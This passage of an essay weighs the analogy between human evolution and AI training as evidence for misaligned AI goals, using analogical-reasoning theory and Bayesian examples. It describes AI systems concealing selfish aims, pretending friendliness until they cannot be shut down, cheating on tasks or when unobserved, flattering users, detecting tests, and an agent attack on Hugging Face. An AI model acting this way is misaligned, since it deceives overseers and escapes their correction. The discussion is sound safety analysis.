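Boudry and Friederich discuss a similar objection, that a selfish AI which understood its situation would try to subvert its domestication. They agree that it would, but they think the objection is nearly circular, because the AI must already be selfish to have a reason to hide. They also see no compelling reason to expect selfishness to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. This is a fair reply to Hendrycks if selection is supposed to explain where the selfishness came from. But selfish aims could have other sources, such as imitation of people, rewarded cheating or the reasoning that Omohundro describes, and they would then persist if selection merely failed to remove them. Concealment can also arise without any motive, as it did in Ofria's digital organisms.

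Scale also matters. A farmer notices when a dog kills sheep, but no one can read everything that thousands of AI agents write, and some of the harm they do may look like success. A dangerous dog can hurt only the people near it, so each failure did limited harm and breeders could learn from their mistakes over many generations.

Developers have some advantages that fox breeders such as Belyaev lacked. They can test the same model in thousands of situations, including ones that differ in a single detail, restore an earlier version if training goes wrong, and look for signs of a hidden aim in its internal activity.

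## How much one case can prove about another

The example of dogs suggests that trained minds will turn out friendly, while human use of contraception suggests that they won't do what their training favoured. People can usually find a species that fits the view of AI they already hold. Whether such a case should change anyone's mind depends on what they want it to prove.

The human case may serve as an existence proof, which shows only that something can happen. If selection by one criterion has produced minds that aim at something else, that one example is enough to show such a result is possible, even if it doesn't closely resemble AI. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts this use of the comparison but argues against almost every other.

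A base rate is how often something happens, and estimating one takes many comparable cases. Here there is only one, because humans are the only species known to have understood natural selection. Laplace's rule of succession shows roughly how little one case settles. If someone starts by treating every possible frequency of mismatch as equally likely and then observes one mismatch in one trial, the rule gives the chance of a mismatch next time as (1 + 1) ÷ (1 + 2), or two-thirds. Even this assumes that evolution and AI training are trials of the same kind, with the same underlying frequency of mismatch.

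Counting other species or individual human desires does not help much. *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* points out that evolution also produced bacteria and trees, which arguably make up more of life than humans do. But a tree has no aims that could match or fail to match what evolution selects for. Among human desires, the taste for sugar no longer serves fitness in rich countries, while parents' care for their children mostly still does. These desires come from one evolutionary history, however, so they are not independent cases.

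The human case can also support an explanation of why mismatches happen. If engineers know that a faulty joint made one bridge collapse, they have reason to worry about every bridge with the same joint. Likewise, if the causes of the human mismatch are also present in AI training, that one example can be strong evidence about AI.

### When a likeness carries over

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes several attempts to say when an argument by analogy is sound. John Stuart Mill proposed counting shared properties, so that if two things agree in nine of ten known properties, there is a 90 per cent chance that they agree in another. But nobody can say how many properties a thing has, and people arguing from an analogy tend to list the similarities while their critics list the differences. Some similarities are also irrelevant. "Has the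 same colour as" among swans follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with" among lines, but the fact that swans of the same colour gather in groups gives no reason to expect congruent lines to do so.

The philosopher Mary Hesse argued in 1966 that an analogy supports an inference only if the features the two cases share are causally connected to the feature one wants to infer. In 1785 Thomas Reid had suggested that other planets might support life because, like Earth, they orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in some cases have moons. On Hesse's view, these similarities support his conclusion only if they help explain why Earth has life.

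Her condition is probably too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory and predicted that metal points would attract lightning too. He was right, although he knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the attraction. Paul Bartha's later account requires a clear connection, which may be causal, statistical or mathematical. It also requires that no feature on which the connection depends is known to be missing from the new case.

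A difference between humans and AI weakens the comparison only if it involves whatever caused the mismatch between human goals and what evolution selected for. The fact that brains are made of cells and computers of silicon is therefore not an objection in itself.

| Feature of the human case | How it contributed to the mismatch | Whether AI training shares it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection acted on behaviour, whatever aims lay behind it | Any drive that led to enough offspring could spread | Largely, though researchers can partly inspect a network's internal activity |
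| Early humans had no concept of fitness | They could not have aimed at it | Not for language models, which learn concepts such as helpfulness from text |
| Genes built a learner and left much to experience | Selection had little control over what an adult came to want | Mostly not, since gradient descent changes the network itself |
| New options appeared after the drives had formed | People could satisfy a drive without serving fitness | Yes, especially for an AI that invents technology |
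| Nobody looked for mismatches or corrected them | They could grow | Not while developers test and retrain their systems |

The CoinRun agent shows that a mismatch can arise even when gradient descent shapes the network directly. Evolution has features that AI training lacks, and these probably made the mismatch in humans larger and more likely. The human case is therefore better evidence that a mismatch can occur in AI than of how large it would be.

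An analogy may also be used only to show that an idea is plausible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two meanings of "plausible", "worth investigating" and "probable to some degree", and says that it is hard to translate one into the other. Charles Darwin introduced natural selection with an analogy to animal breeding. He claimed that the analogy made his hypothesis "in some very slight degree, in itself probable", and then tried to find out how many facts the hypothesis could explain.

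### The weak and strong readings

In the discussion of his post *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Kaj Sotala distinguished a weak and a strong reading of the argument from evolution. On the weak reading, a drive continues to shape behaviour regardless of why selection favoured it, so an AI that pursues the intended goal in one setting may drift from it by an unknown amount in another. On the strong reading, the human case gives good reason to expect an AI to drift catastrophically far. Sotala accepts the weak reading but rejects the strong one because people still want most of what their ancestors wanted, including children.

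The critic who raised the example of AlphaGo replied that the weak reading is "the only and sufficient argument" for inner misalignment and a sharp left turn. Some drives, such as the one behind breathing, more or less fix what a creature does. With abstract drives such as curiosity and altruism, the creature reasons about how to act, so its behaviour can change abruptly once new methods exist. For most of history nobody could eradicate a disease, but people eventually eradicated smallpox without having evolved a new drive to do it.

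Sotala answered that ancient people would have understood this achievement and might have cheered the doctors. If an AI extended its drives to new situations in the same way, people would generally be happy with the result.

The eradication of smallpox is a reassuring example because people approve of the drives behind it. The critic also described an AI that wants to make tiny metal squiggles and keeps people happy only while they can switch it off. Its drive stays the same when it gains power, just as altruism did when people gained vaccines, but the result is fatal. The weak reading is therefore enough to justify finding out what drives a system has before giving it power. Forecasting catastrophe also requires an estimate of how often training produces drives like the one for squiggles.

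### A worked example

Bayes' theorem offers a way to compare the weight of the human case with that of other evidence. The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that powerful AI systems usually end up with aims their trainers did not intend. If this is true, suppose there was a 90 per cent chance that humans would end up with aims other than fitness. If it is false, suppose the chance was still 60 per cent, because early humans could not have aimed at fitness in any case. The human outcome is then 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5 times as likely if the claim about AI is true. Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds of the claim by this ratio, raising them from 1:1 to 1.5:1, a probability of 60 per cent.

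If tests on AI systems then gave results five times as likely if mismatch is not the rule as if it is, the odds would fall to 1.5 ÷ 5 = 0.3, a probability of about 23 per cent. Results that favoured mismatch by the same factor would instead raise the odds to 7.5, or about 88 per cent.

| Starting belief that mismatch is the rule | After the human case | Then after reassuring tests | Or after worrying tests |
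|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 3% | 45% |
| 50% | 60% | 23% | 88% |
| 90% | 93% | 73% | 99% |

People who disagree about evolution would mostly disagree about the ratio of 1.5. Someone who thinks humans had only a 10 per cent chance of a mismatch if mismatch is not the rule would use a ratio of 9, and the human case alone would raise their confidence that it is the rule from 50 to 90 per cent. The features of evolution that AI training lacks are reasons to use a smaller ratio, because they would lead us to expect a mismatch in humans however AI turns out.

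Nobody can rerun human evolution, but developers can test many AI systems. If four independent results each had the same likelihood ratio as the human case, 1.5, their combined ratio would be 1.5⁴, or about 5. In practice it would take more than four results to reach that ratio, because similar models tend to give similar results.

Analogies do not fit this method neatly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that a single statement can capture everything an analogical argument contributes. People also knew about contraception long before they thought about AI, so contraception isn't new evidence that could change their beliefs.

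### Direct evidence

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that direct evidence about AI systems now far outweighs the comparison with evolution. When predicting the casualties of the next war, it is reasonable to start from the fact that most wars have had fewer than a million. But it would be absurd to estimate the casualties of the war between Russia and Ukraine this way, because there is evidence about that war itself. Similarly, a broad comparison with evolution may have been reasonable in 2005, but researchers can now observe how trained systems behave in unfamiliar conditions, and even poor evidence of this kind is better than the analogy.

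The essay gives an example of how comparisons with animals can mislead. In 2015 its author expected any AI capable of intelligent behaviour to have easily observable goals, because the two go together in animals. Language models later learned to hold intelligent conversations while showing little sign of any goals.

This is a strong argument about existing systems. But nobody has observed a superintelligence, so it is more like the next war. Recent wars would still be a better guide to the next one than all the wars in history, and today's AI systems may similarly be a better guide to superintelligence than evolution is. That doesn't make the direct evidence reassuring, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face six months after the essay appeared.

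The essay also rejects evolution as a teaching aid. It argues that unless the comparison is accurate enough to prove the strong conclusion, it gives people a false sense that they understand AI. This overlooks that an inaccurate analogy can still guide research. Some nineteenth-century physicists compared atoms to tuning forks and searched the light that atoms emit for patterns like musical harmonics. The comparison gave them something definite to look for, though quantum theory later showed it was wrong. The danger is that researchers become attached to a bad analogy and keep producing data that fit it.

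### Whether the argument can fail a test

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make the harsher charge that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is in practice unfalsifiable because it predicts only what superintelligences will do. The three critics founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, so they have a stake in the answer. They do not demand evidence from a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet, but they argue that a theory about training should make predictions about earlier systems too.

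In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misbehaviour by current AI systems, including cheating on programming tasks, flattering users and an episode in which xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". They think this is just what one would expect from a system with alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that such behaviour is rare and that every example is recognizably human. One reader answered that human drives would be little comfort, because a single superintelligent human with selfish aims could also cause a disaster.

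Yudkowsky and Soares give friendly behaviour much less weight. They call language models "noisy sources of evidence" because developers train them repeatedly until they say friendly things. Barnett and colleagues object that one could dismiss anybody's behaviour this way. A coworker who brings homemade cookies might be planning to poison the office, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

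A chatbot's claim to be friendly is weaker evidence than a coworker's bringing cookies, because the chatbot was trained to sound friendly. If 99 per cent of well-meaning chatbots and 95 per cent of ill-meaning ones would make the claim, hearing it raises the odds that a chatbot is well-meaning by a factor of only 1.04. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that such claims show little. But they can't count bad behaviour in a revealing test as support for their view and ignore good behaviour in the same test. If catching a model cheating when it believes nobody is watching makes mismatch more likely, then finding that it doesn't cheat must make mismatch at least slightly less likely.

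The charge is most damaging to the strong reading. The weak reading does predict that some existing systems will pursue things that merely accompanied success in training, as the CoinRun agent did.

### Human descendants

In Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson objects that the argument for fearing AI also applies to human descendants. He divides future creatures into a small "us" and a big "them". If training or selection changes "them", and nobody can predict what they will want, the argument implies that they will kill us once they are powerful enough, which few people accept about their own great-grandchildren.

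Some of the people Hanson spoke to replied that AI may change much faster. He answers that human culture also changes values quickly, and that clock time matters less than how much the creatures experience. Others replied that human desires are harder to reshape than an AI's, but he thinks culture makes people quite pliable too. He also doubts that all influence over AI must come early, because there might be a long period in which people see how systems behave and reward them accordingly.

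Hanson is right that change alone cannot make descendants dangerous. Bartha's account suggests a better reason to treat AIs differently from our great-grandchildren. Great-grandchildren will probably have human brains, childhoods and parents, which are among the causes of human values, so we can fairly safely infer their values from those of people today. An AI has none of these, though it does learn from human writing, and we cannot learn from evolution how much of human values it acquires that way.

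### From present systems to more capable ones

Some defenders say their argument never depended on evolution. A reader of *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues without it that a good training score doesn't show how a system achieves it, so nobody can be confident how the system will behave in new conditions without studying it further. On this view, evolution is one piece of evidence for the general point, perhaps the central example, so showing that gradient descent differs from natural selection would weaken the argument only a little. But this version supports only the weak reading, and it makes further study of AI systems the natural next step.

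Studying less capable AI systems may reveal little about much more capable ones. A reader of Barnett and colleagues argues that some dangerous behaviour will appear only in systems able to plan it, and that when researchers produce it in an experiment before then, people dismiss the experiment as artificial.

The worked example can include this doubt. Suppose the reassuring results had a 50 per cent chance of appearing if mismatch is not the rule and a 10 per cent chance if it is, a ratio of 5. Suppose also that there is an even chance that present systems provide no evidence about later ones, in which case the results had a 30 per cent chance of appearing whether or not mismatch is the rule. Averaging across the two possibilities gives 40 and 20 per cent, so the ratio falls to 2. The person who reached 60 per cent on the human case would then go down to 43 per cent rather than 23.

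The human case has one advantage as evidence, because human abilities grew enormously after human drives had formed. Present AI systems are closer to future ones in how developers train them. Systems of intermediate ability could combine both advantages. Yudkowsky and Soares think such systems will not help enough, because methods that work on an AI too weak to kill everyone must also work, on the first try, on one that could. Barnett and colleagues expect a long series of intermediate systems, which they compare to Microsoft, a company that nobody could easily shut down but that could not take over the world.

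Evidence from such systems would be more relevant than any available now, but harder to interpret, because the systems may also be better at recognizing when they are being tested.
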